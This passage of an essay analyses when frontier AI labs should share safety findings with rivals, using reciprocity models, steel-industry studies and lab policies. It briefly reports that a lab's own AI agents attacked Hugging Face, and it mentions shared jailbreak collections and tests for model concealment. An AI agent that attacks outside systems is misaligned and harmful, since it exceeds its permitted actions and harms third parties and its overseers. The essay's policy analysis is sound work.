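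Finley (2023) argues in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that, on a view of this kind, the defaulter wrongs both the people left without help and the people who step in, because the latter take on a burden that wasn't theirs. Finley calls this second wrong "burden dumping". If A spends $50m replacing part of C's work, A has a complaint against C and can ask for the $50m back, even if the public was right to expect the work from A.

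C might answer that it has never dumped a burden on anyone, since labs are free to choose which safety projects to support. Finley considers the same excuse from a person who has a duty to help but no duty to join any particular rescue, and argues that burden dumping can occur in this case as well as when someone has a duty to join a specific rescue. C would have a better answer if it did comparable work elsewhere, for example by paying for independent tests that all labs could use, but a lab that does nothing anywhere can't use its freedom to choose as an excuse.

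These arguments don't show that A must keep the total unchanged whatever it costs. Stemplowska's case depends on dire need, and there is usually a limit to how much a helper must give up. If B also defaulted and A had to spend $300m every year to do the work of three labs, A could reasonably object to the amount. But suppose another $50m from A would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.002 percentage points. By the earlier figures, the public would gain $200m. A's complaint of unfairness has some weight, but it seems weaker than a $200m loss to people who never agreed to bear the risk.

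There is also the practical objection that C has less reason to do its work if it knows A and B will always do it. The adult at the pond can't teach anyone a lesson in time to save the child, and a lab that knows of an urgent flaw can't teach C one in time either. C's future behaviour matters more with methods that labs share year after year. Even so, the objection gives A a reason to press C for its share, but doesn't show that the danger to the public has become C's concern alone.

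### When doing one's own part costs more

C's failure to do its part can also make A's original share more burdensome. This is a different problem from the extra work C leaves undone, because A isn't doing any of C's work.

Suppose the $50m cost of sharing a package consists of $20m in staff time and $30m in lost lead. When all three labs share, each loses some of its lead but gains some of its rivals' knowledge. Now suppose C keeps its findings and spends the $100m it saves on products that compete with A's. Because C is now a stronger competitor, the lead A loses by sharing with it is worth $50m instead of $30m. Sharing with C therefore costs A $70m, so sharing with both rivals costs $120m and leaves A $40m behind.

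If the compliance condition limits the sacrifice a duty requires, A need not accept this increase and can cap its spending at $100m. It could send B the whole package for $50m and spend the other $50m sending C about 70% of its package, starting with the findings that protect the most people. A view that fixes what A must do, regardless of the sacrifice, would still require A to send C the full package.

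Miller's argument doesn't help A here. C may well remain responsible for its own work, but A was responsible from the start for sharing with C. A has to argue that sharing has become too great a burden, and C's bad behavior alone doesn't establish that.

If lab C fails to share its safety research, lab A gives up more by sharing its own, mainly when A's methods would help C win customers. C's failure barely changes what A gives up by issuing a hazard warning, so rising competition is a poor excuse for delaying one.

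If other labs don't do their part, A's effort could also do less good. A lab that slows down to be careful may achieve little if a careless rival overtakes it. AI companies rely heavily on this point when they explain why some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do.

### What labs promise whatever their rivals do

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The previous policy had committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risks at acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0 describes AI risk as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible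 ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automatic filters and checks on trusted users, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, it recommends that developers make a strong case that not even customers backed by the most capable states would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It lists measures of its own for that stage but says it can't commit to the full recommendation alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy had presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as commitments that Anthropic would meet by itself.

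An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong case for safety | At least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
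| A rival has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's commitment in the first situation applies whether or not its rivals are careful, since its lead lets it wait without falling behind. This suggests that the policy depends more on how much caution would hurt Anthropic's competitive position than on whether rivals have done their fair share. The commitment in the second situation applies only if every relevant rival is careful. If B is careful but C isn't, and both are about to build such models, C's carelessness is enough to lift this commitment to delay, much as C's default excused both A and B under the rule that protected each lab's final position.

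Later versions have softened this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, keeps the three commitments but adds that they don't prevent the company from being cautious in other circumstances. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer in cases the appendix doesn't cover. This expresses an attitude more than a promise, since the company could consider a pause and decide against it.

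In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy for handling severe risks, the company also says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

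The condition about overall risk stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards merely because a rival has gained an unfair advantage. OpenAI could meet the condition if, for example, C had already released a model that gave attackers everything they wanted. Strict limits on OpenAI's model would then protect fewer people, since attackers could use C's. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the condition, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its safeguards no longer matter much.

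The framework is also changing. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version and had paused its largest planned frontier training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons for the added urgency: the attack by OpenAI's own AI agents on Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. Neither reason depended on what rivals were doing, which suggests that a lab may accept delay on its own when the danger comes from its own systems.

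Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew the line between acting alone and acting together in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, so that work on safety could keep up. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
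2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the approach too. The second step needs other companies to take part, and Amodei says some forms of it would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards while legislators deliberate, and that permanent evaluators would help by making promises verifiable.

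The division is sensible. Evaluators can find problems at Anthropic even if no one is watching OpenAI, so the first step does some good even if no rival follows. A limit on the speed of progress hurts a company much more, and does less good, if its rivals keep going. But even a promise that a company can keep alone may hurt it more than it expected. Amodei wrote in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger thezvi welcomed this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but complained that the labs weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

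These policies all concern a lab's own safeguards and the pace of its work. None of the commitments described here makes sharing safety findings depend on what rivals share. The main reason for making promises about pace conditional is that a lab that pauses alone may let a rival with a less safe system take the lead. That reason doesn't easily apply to sharing, because giving the rival a safety finding usually makes its system safer. It would apply if the rival used the finding to speed up, or if sharing set the lab so far back that it could no longer do safety research.

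In his November essay, Amodei mentions sharing when he explains how Anthropic hoped to make the whole industry safer. Other companies could adopt published technical safety innovations, and responsible practices could spread as companies competed for staff. He describes publication as a way to improve his rivals' behaviour and doesn't require them to improve first.

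## Conditional sharing as a way to make rivals share

Amodei hopes that rivals will take up the safety work Anthropic publishes. A lab could instead withhold its findings until rivals share theirs. It could do this without claiming that they owe it anything. It would only have to expect that this condition will make them share, and that people will be safer as a result.

A reciprocity condition produces the best results when the lab never has to enforce it. The rival shares its findings to avoid losing access to the lab's, and both keep sharing. If the rival still refuses, the lab has withheld research that would have made the rival's systems safer, and has gained nothing in return.

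### When the threat of stopping works

Suppose labs A and C exchange packages of findings once a year. As in the earlier example, a package costs the sender $50m and is worth $80m to the recipient, so each lab gains $30m a year. Both understand that if either sends nothing, the other will stop sharing for good.

C could take A's package this year and withhold its own. It would gain $80m once and nothing afterwards. Whether this tempts C depends on δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year. If δ is 0.8, C values a dollar next year at 80 cents today and a dollar the year after at 64 cents. Companies prefer money sooner, which lowers δ. Any chance that the exchange will end because a lab closes, changes hands or wins the race also lowers it.

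Write g for the value of the package a lab receives and k for the cost of the one it gives. If C goes on sharing, its gains add up to

(g − k) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (g − k)/(1 − δ).

If it cheats, it gets g. Sharing is at least as good for C when (g − k)/(1 − δ) ≥ g, which simplifies to

δ ≥ k/g.

With these figures, δ must be at least 50/80, or 0.625, for C to share. Cheating is worth $80m to C, while sharing is worth $150m if δ is 0.8 but only $60m if δ is 0.5. If δ is only the chance that the exchange lasts another year, the labs must expect an average of at least 2.7 exchanges, counting the current one.

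If C withholds one package, it saves k now but loses a package worth g a year later, so it shares if δg is at least k. A can therefore make its threat more effective by asking for something that costs C less. If A accepted a return that cost C $10m instead of $50m, such as a year's test reports on C's own models, C would share at any δ above 0.125.

But the threat does nothing to start an exchange. If A and C each expect the other to send nothing, each does best by sending nothing, no matter how much they value the future.

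### Withholding that nobody notices

A can see what C sends but not what C has found. If C sends little of value, A might need years to learn whether C had a poor year or withheld its best work.

Suppose A takes m years to notice and stop. C still saves k this year, but the package it loses is now m years away and worth only δ^m × g to it today. The condition becomes

δ^m ≥ k/g.

| Years until A stops sharing | δ needed | Exchanges the labs must expect on average |
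|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 17.5 |

If a lab takes four years to notice that a rival is withholding research, the labs need to expect about nine annual exchanges for conditional sharing to work, which is a long time in an industry this young. Hazard warnings are especially hard to police. Lab A will probably learn eventually that Lab C had a useful testing method, because C's staff will mention it or move to another company. But if C finds a flaw in A's model and says nothing, A may never learn that C knew.

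Secrecy causes the same trouble for agreements about speed. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race under a shared risk of disaster. In the model, the firms find it harder to maintain a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

An outside inspector could shorten the delay. OpenAI cites the nuclear power industry, which set up a private regulator, INPO, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO can evaluate plants and share the results within the industry, so operators don't have to rely on what their competitors volunteer.

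### Threats that hurt the lab making them

The calculation so far ignores what A gains when C's systems become less dangerous. Call that gain s. Withholding a package saves A only k − s, and if C gains equally from a safer A, the condition for both labs becomes

δ^m ≥ (k − s)/g.

The table uses the earlier assumption that each lab has $500bn at stake in a catastrophe.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe from one package (percentage points) | s | δ needed if noticed after one year | δ needed if noticed after four years |
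|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | $10m | 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 0.008 | $40m | 0.125 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | $50m | Any | Any |
| 0.1 | $500m | Any | Any |

Once s exceeds k for both labs, each would share anyway, so neither needs a threat.

The difficulty arises when the labs differ. Suppose A is already careful and C is not. C gains almost nothing if A becomes safer still, so C's s is close to zero and only the fear of losing A's packages would make it share. But A gains $500m when C uses A's findings. C can work this out, keep its own research, and expect A to go on sending its findings, especially the most important ones, which A can least credibly threaten to withhold.

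A might still stop sharing for a while if it thought C would give in. If s is $60m, a year of withholding costs A $10m, which a single package from C would more than repay. If s is $500m, the year costs A $450m, and A would need nearly six years of C's packages to recover it.

If A defends the condition by its results, it must count the results for the public too. Whether A may put people at risk in order to bargain is a separate question. Suppose A withholds a method worth $200m a year to the public for one year, and C would share its findings for five years if it gave in. If C's findings are also worth $200m a year to the public, the policy breaks even when C has a one-in-five chance of giving in. If they are worth only $40m a year, because A is already careful, C would have to be certain to give in. These figures leave out one benefit, since standing firm against C may discourage B from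 trying the same thing.

### Tit-for-tat and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy than ending all cooperation over one missing package. A lab shares the first time, and after that does whatever the other lab did last time. The strategy became famous around 1980, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments between computer programs playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, which was among the simplest programs and won both tournaments.

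If the other lab plays tit-for-tat, C again saves k by withholding once and loses g the next time, so the condition is still δ ≥ k/g. Tit-for-tat's advantage over stopping for good is that C can restore the exchange by sharing again.

Tit-for-tat works badly when labs make mistakes. Suppose C has a poor year and A wrongly concludes that C is holding back. A withholds its next package, C responds by withholding the one after, and the two labs take turns punishing each other. Each then gains $80m one year and loses $50m the next, an average of $15m a year instead of $30m. A second mistake during this cycle may lead both to stop sharing altogether. OpenAI warned of such spirals, in which one party's loss of trust leads others to stop cooperating, but added that growing trust can spread in the same way.

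Generous tit-for-tat avoids endless feuds by sometimes ignoring an apparent default. If A forgives with probability q, C loses A's next package only with probability 1 − q. C still does better by sharing as long as

(1 − q) × δ × g ≥ k.

If C cares about next year almost as much as this year, A can forgive with probability up to 1 − k/g, or 0.375. At that rate, a feud that began with a mistake ends after fewer than two further retaliations on average. If δ is 0.8, A can forgive only about 22% of the time, and at 0.625 it can't forgive at all. In practice, A might let one thin package pass and ask questions after the second, rather than forgive at random, but if C can predict that rule, it also knows how often it can cheat safely.

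Forgiveness helps because A can't see what C has kept back, but the strategy fails if A judges C's honesty too poorly. Suppose A detects 90% of withholding but also suspects C in 20% of the years when C shared everything. Withholding raises C's chance of losing the next package from 20% to 90%. This costs C 70% of $80m, or $56m, which is just over the $50m it saves. If A's rate of false alarms rises to 30%, withholding costs C only $48m, and C gains by cheating however much it values the future. Extra forgiveness would strengthen that incentive. A needs better information, for example from an auditor who can see C's unpublished results.

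### How much one lab's sharing asks of another

These strategies assume that labs care only about their own gains. But people contribute to lifeboat services, trade unions and office parties even when they could easily leave it to others. Sugden (1984) explained this in *Reciprocity* by supposing that most people think free-riding is wrong and pursue their own interests within that limit.

His principle of reciprocity applies to any member of a group in which everyone else is making an effort of at least e towards some public good. If the single level of effort she would most like everyone in the group to make, herself included, is e or higher, she has an obligation to the group to make an effort of at least e.

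Sugden contrasts his principle with a stricter rule, under which each person must give whatever she would want everyone to give, even if nobody else gives anything. His principle never requires anyone to do more than the others in the group. He asks why someone should have to help people who refuse to help her, but in the case he discusses, the only beneficiaries are the contributor and the people refusing. A safety finding also protects people outside the labs, who have refused nothing, so his question has less force there.

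Under Sugden's principle, any collection of people can count as a group, so C's refusal to share doesn't end A's obligations to B. If A and B can share with each other only, each gains $30m and would want both to share, so each owes the other as much as the other gives. If whatever they share also reaches C, each loses $20m and would prefer that neither shared, so on these figures the principle requires nothing of either.

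Sugden's model is discouraging for a lab that hopes to lead by example. In the model, if one person already gives more than another, giving still more does not change the other's contribution. An increase can create a new obligation only for someone who had been giving the same amount. If A spends $100m a year on sharing and C spends $20m, A's move to $150m gives C no further reason to spend more.

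The theory also predicts that voluntary contributions will usually fall short. Even identical people can get stuck at a low level, each willing to give more if the others would but unwilling to go first. When people differ, those who want the good most hold back, because the others would not match them and would have no obligation to. The labs differ greatly in size and in how seriously they take the danger, so under a rule of matching one another they would probably settle near the level the less worried labs prefer. That level would also depend heavily on whether they measure effort in hours, in money or as a share of income, all of which Sugden allows.

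### Sharing an idea because a better one may come back

A lab may also share with a competitor because the competitor can improve on what it receives. In 2008, the economist Jeremy Stein modelled a conversation in which two competitors take turns. Each new idea lowers a firm's costs, but a firm can think of the next idea only if the other has honestly told it the last one. A firm that keeps its idea to itself keeps a small lead, but it also ends the conversation.

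Three quantities decide whether the firms keep talking: the probability p that the listener comes up with a further idea, the value β of each idea relative to the one before, and the fraction θ of customers that the firms compete for. In Stein's main example, they keep sharing if

p × β ≥ θ.

If the listener has a 50% chance of improving on the idea and each idea is worth 95% of the previous one, the firms keep talking as long as they compete for less than about 47% of their customers. If the chance of an improvement is 80%, the limit rises to 76%.

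This kind of exchange needs no punishment for cheating, because a firm that withholds an idea loses the improvement that would have followed from it. Stein also shows that honest sharing would break down if each firm could think of the next idea without hearing the last. This would happen even in a conversation with no fixed end, because neither firm could detect a lie until the conversation was over.

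Under this model, labs may gain more from sharing unfinished work than finished work. If A shows B a concealment test that still misses some cases, B's researchers may find out why and send back a better version. A finished test gives B all the benefit but leaves B little to improve and send back. The model is much less helpful with C if C has few safety researchers, since p is then close to zero.

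Stein also considers whether a firm would repeat what it has learned to a third firm. It would be giving away everything from the first conversation in the hope of one more improvement, so the more it knows, the less willing it is to talk. With the even chance and 95% figures above and a tenth of customers in common, a firm starts a second conversation only if the first produced six ideas or fewer. The most valuable ideas therefore tend to stay among a few firms. Among labs, A and B might pool their best methods while C hears only about the minor ones.

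### How people share in experiments

In 2001, the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr published a test of conditional cooperation. They put 44 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, which paid all four members 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. Each token contributed therefore cost the giver 0.6 tokens and left the group as a whole 0.6 tokens better off. Each student said how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, and these answers could determine what they were paid.

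About half the students gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing no matter what the others gave, and 14% matched the others up to a point and then gave less. In 2018, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled 17 later experiments of this kind and found that about 60% of participants were conditional cooperators and about a fifth were free riders.

The students played only once, so they couldn't have been trying to influence later rounds. Many people evidently like to match others even when they gain nothing by it. But the conditional cooperators in the 2001 experiment tended to give somewhat less than the average they were matching. If everyone does this repeatedly, contributions shrink even without free riders. If each lab shared 80% as much as the others had the year before, sharing would fall to about a third of its starting level after five years. A lab that wants sharing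 to last should at least match its rivals in full.

Applying these results to companies is risky, because students risk only pocket money, while a lab's managers risk their shareholders' money and have lawyers to advise them. Gächter, von Krogh and Haefliger (2010) came closer to the labs' problem in *Initiating private-collective innovation*. They studied innovators who pay for their own research and could share the results when no community of contributors exists yet. They predicted what self-interested innovators would do and tested the predictions in a laboratory experiment.

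Gächter and colleagues concluded that sharing knowledge is a coordination game with more than one stable outcome. Two innovators may share if both expect sharing, but they keep quiet if both expect secrecy. In some situations participants shared much more than self-interest predicted, which suggests that they also cared about fairness. But the paper's title calls knowledge sharing fragile, which is a particular problem for a lab that opens with a threat. If A first tells C that it will send nothing without a return, C may infer that A expects secrecy. Tit-for-tat is better here because it starts by sharing.

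### Know-how traded between steelmakers

In *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), von Hippel found that engineers at competing steel companies traded technical knowledge on condition that they got some in return. He interviewed managers at eleven American minimills, which make steel from scrap. He chose the four largest in the industry and six others at random, then added Quanex after other firms told him it behaved differently. All except Quanex traded know-how, sometimes with direct rivals.

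In a typical trade, an engineer with a production problem phoned an engineer at another company, who would help if the information wasn't vital to their own firm and the caller seemed likely to be useful later. Some firms trained competitors' workers for free or sent staff to help set up equipment. Nobody kept accounts, but people felt strongly obliged to return favours. A manager at Bayou Steel said, "How much is exchanged depends on what the other guy knows". Quanex explained that it had nothing to learn from the minimills, and that secrecy was normal among specialty steel makers, which it considered its real competitors.

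Von Hippel explains the trading with a prisoner's dilemma like the one between A and C. A firm earns R from a piece of know-how even if its trading partner has it too, and an extra ΔR as long as the partner doesn't. When two firms swap, each gains R and gives up ΔR. Trading can be profitable over many rounds if R > ΔR, that is, if g > k.

Most of the know-how met this condition because any competent engineer could have worked it out with some time and money. When the extra advantage was large, trading stopped. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally shared freely with rivals, stopped before the competition for a big government contract, and resumed once the contract was awarded. Mistakes could also be costly. One minimill earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining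 the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

*Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader, 1990) tested the idea with a larger survey of the same industry. Schrader sent questionnaires to 477 technical managers at minimills and specialty steel companies and received 294 usable replies. Of the respondents, 83% had given information to someone at another steel company in the previous year. He asked half of the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused, which gave him 119 transfers and 85 refusals to compare.

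In 72.6% of the transfers, the manager expected that helping would improve their own chances of getting information later. This expectation distinguished transfers from refusals better than any other factor Schrader measured. Managers were less likely to help a direct competitor, but 29.4% of the transfers went to probable competitors. They were more willing to help if the caller could easily have learned the same thing elsewhere. Whether the caller was a friend made no clear difference.

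Schrader also found that managers were more likely to help callers with strong technical knowledge, who could offer more in return, and that how much the caller needed the information had no detectable effect on the decision. Conditional sharing therefore directs knowledge to the firms best able to reciprocate, and the least careful lab may not be among them.

Schrader also found that managers at firms that took part in the trading rated their firms' economic success at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 at firms that stayed out. But managers were rating their own companies, and successful firms may simply have had more to trade. His survey also recorded whether managers expected a return, not whether they got one. The two studies show that competitors can keep up conditional sharing for years, but not that refusing to share makes a secretive firm open up. Quanex seems to have stayed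 secretive with little regret.

### A few labs and a race that may end soon

The steelmakers' experience probably applies best to small pieces of practical help, such as how to run a test efficiently or why a safeguard keeps blocking harmless requests. An engineer can judge what such help is worth and whether the person asking is likely to help in return. Von Hippel cites people in the oil and chemical industries who say that companies there use formal licences instead for valuable know-how. A major safety method would similarly need a contract.

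Information about safety hazards may be easier to share than other knowledge. Von Hippel mentions that chemical companies may themselves benefit from sharing information about the dangers of dioxin with each other. Managers in Schrader's survey also seemed more willing to share information in areas where firms competed little, including compliance with environmental and safety rules, though this result depended on how he handled missing answers.

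When there are only a few labs, cheating is easier to notice, but a cheater may have less to lose. The minimills and specialty steelmakers in Schrader's survey belonged to an industry of 127 companies, where word of uncooperative behaviour travelled fast, so a firm that cheated one partner could lose several. Lab C has only two partners, A and B. If it withholds its findings from both, it saves $100m. It loses findings worth $160m if both stop sharing with it in return, but only $80m if A alone does, and then withholding pays. A's threat also fails if B passes A's findings on to C. The steelmakers' custom was not to repeat information received from another firm, but to tell anyone who asked where to find it.

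The greatest difference is that the steelmakers expected to be in business together for many years, whereas some people at AI labs expect the race to be decided soon. In Gan's baseline, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs knew exactly when the race would end, neither would have a reason to share in the last exchange. The threat of losing that exchange would then give neither a reason to share in the one before, and so on back to the first, so the labs would never cooperate.

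Labs don't know when the race will end, so suppose it is equally likely to end in any given month it is still running. Whether C does better by sharing then depends on how long it can withhold before A responds, compared with how long the race is likely to last. The table shows the longest delay in A's response at which C still does better by sharing, ignoring any preference for getting money sooner.

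| Average time until the race ends | Longest delay if s is zero | Longest delay if s is $10m |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 18 months | 8.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 3 years | 17 months | 25 months |
| 5 years | 28 months | 42 months |

Swapping smaller packages more often helps only if it lets A notice withholding sooner. If A takes a year to notice, C can withhold twelve monthly packages as easily as one annual package. With an average of 18 months left, reviewing exchanges once a year would already be too slow when s is zero.

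Labs may also lose more by sharing near the end of the race. In Gan's calibration, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the market against a rival by 2.5. As the end approaches, labs may stop sharing findings, as aerospace firms stop sharing know-how before a big contract. But Gan also puts three-quarters of the danger at full speed in roughly the last three months, when systems are most capable, so s rises as well as k. If a finding would prevent enough of that danger, A gains by sending it even though C won't have time to return the favour. If it would not, A's threat to withhold it will have little effect on C, because C has almost no future exchanges left to lose.

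## What current agreements and bills ask in return

Lab A has to threaten C mainly because they haven't settled beforehand what C must give in return for A's findings, which a written agreement could do. How well an agreement deals with free-riding depends on who may receive findings, what recipients must give, who checks that they give it, and what happens to a member that only takes. Since 2025, large US labs have set up one sharing scheme and discussed two other arrangements. Members of Congress have also proposed a law to protect such cooperation from antitrust (competition law) claims.

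| Arrangement | Who may receive | What a recipient must give | Who checks | What happens to a member that only takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, signed March 2025 | Six member companies | No fixed amount made public | Not public | Not public |
| Cross-testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, discussed in 2026 | Each of the two companies | Access to its own released models | Each company | The other can stop testing or sue |
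| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | Members, who would get standards more than findings | Compliance with the standards | Probably certified auditors | Not settled |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, proposed | Companies and other bodies outside the federal government | Nothing, but they must use the information for security | Courts and the Justice Department | Nothing |

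### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its information-sharing agreement. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they share voluntarily, only with one another, and they share only three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities include "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Threats include clues about who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how. Capabilities of concern are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

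These are mostly hazard warnings. A's test for concealment does not obviously belong among them, although an alarming result from it might. In practice the members have gone somewhat further. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress report from the Frontier Model Forum, mentions collections of jailbreaks that members have shared. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either harmless or dangerous work in biology and computer security.

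The progress report describes what the members have shared as a group, so outsiders can't tell whether all six contribute or two supply nearly everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls information sharing "typically bidirectional" and says its reciprocal character makes it depend heavily on trust. The Forum thus expects members to give as well as take, but it describes no minimum contribution and no penalty for giving nothing.

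The agreement is unpublished, and Felstead notes that very few details of how members share are public. It may or may not let a member send a warning to only some of the others, or let the Forum suspend a company that never contributes. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director calls it a voluntary "side agreement" and says that all the members are party to it. If it is as voluntary as that sounds, a member that shares nothing breaks no promise, though it may still owe the others something under the principle of fair play.

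Recipients must accept limits on how they use what they get. They may use it only for safety and security, and permitted uses include detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and planning for incidents. A member therefore can't use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to build a more capable product. This protects the giver's commercial lead, which makes sharing less risky and weakens the case for demanding something in return. But if the shared information makes a member's model safer, the limits don't stop that member from releasing it sooner.

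Requiring a minimum contribution might not help much. The Forum warns that vague sharing schemes can overwhelm members with low-value information, and Meserole told Congress that channels should prioritize useful signals over volume. If every member had to share ten reports a year, a company with three serious findings would probably add seven trivial ones. The Forum could instead ask each member to run an agreed set of tests and report the results, even when it finds nothing. That would be easier to check, and a company that found no problems would still have met the requirement.

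The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its members don't include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The Forum's plan doesn't mention any contribution that newcomers would have to make.

### The cross-testing deal

OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a proposed contract that came much closer to a reciprocity condition. Neither company could test the other's released models without opening its own to testing.

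News reports disagree about what became of the cross-testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic, and none shows that the companies signed it. SBS News' *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of a report by The Information, places the negotiations in early 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the negotiations as still going on in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a claim that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan is writing for investors and relies on another outlet's summary.

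They had tested each other's models in a similar way in the summer of 2025 and published the weaknesses they found. Under a binding contract, a company could have sued a rival that used its tests and then refused it access.

Labs that give each other equal access may not benefit equally. Suppose A and C each spend a month testing the other's model, and A finds twenty serious flaws in C's model while C finds two in A's. C gains much more, though both have given a month's work. This kind of exchange suits a careless lab, which might have no safety methods to trade but can still offer access to its model and a few engineers. It also helps the public, since the lab whose model has the most flaws gets the most warnings.

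The contract would have made testing conditional, so if C stopped testing A's model, A could reasonably stop testing C's. But A should still have to report any dangerous flaw it had already found.

The deal's terms left out unreleased models, so Anthropic would have had no right to test the unreleased model behind the attack on Hugging Face. Elon Musk proposed in September that rival labs review one another's models before release. That would cover more of the danger, but each lab would have to show competitors its most valuable secrets.

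Ehsan suggests one reason lawyers might object even to testing released models is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. A tester sends a model thousands of questions, and the answers are what it would need to copy the model. The promise to keep no data addresses this, although each company would have to trust the other to delete what it collected.

The other reason is liability. If A warns C about a flaw and C releases the model anyway, anyone harmed by the flaw can cite the warning in court. C may therefore prefer not to receive warnings, even if A asks for nothing in return. The rivals that most need a finding may not want it, though a lab deciding whether to demand something in return tends to assume that they do. The risk of a lawsuit does help the public in one way, because it gives a lab that has been warned more reason to fix the flaw.

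### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would ask its members to act safely more than to share findings. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's standards would cover how labs test models before release, which safety incidents they report, and how outside auditors qualify for certification. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

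The planners modelled the Authority on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator. FINRA is a private organisation, but it can fine or expel its members, and a broker that deals with the American public generally has to belong. A federal agency also supervises it. The planned Authority has no similar legal backing, and the companies haven't settled what enforcement powers it will have. Expulsion would hurt a lab only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

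Members would report safety incidents, but it isn't clear whether other members would see them. The Forum distinguishes sharing from incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from a company to an authority. It warns that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a duty to report. A standards body could avoid this by keeping the two channels separate and by passing urgent warnings to every developer that needs them, even if it has never reported anything.

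Some of the industry opposes the plan. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is said to have advised President Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out, it would still benefit from any reduction in the danger from its rivals' models. But Meta could not avoid this benefit, and Simmons thinks people rarely accept benefits of that kind, so the members would have trouble arguing that Meta owed them compliance in return. They could more plausibly argue that any company with dangerous models owes the public the same care.

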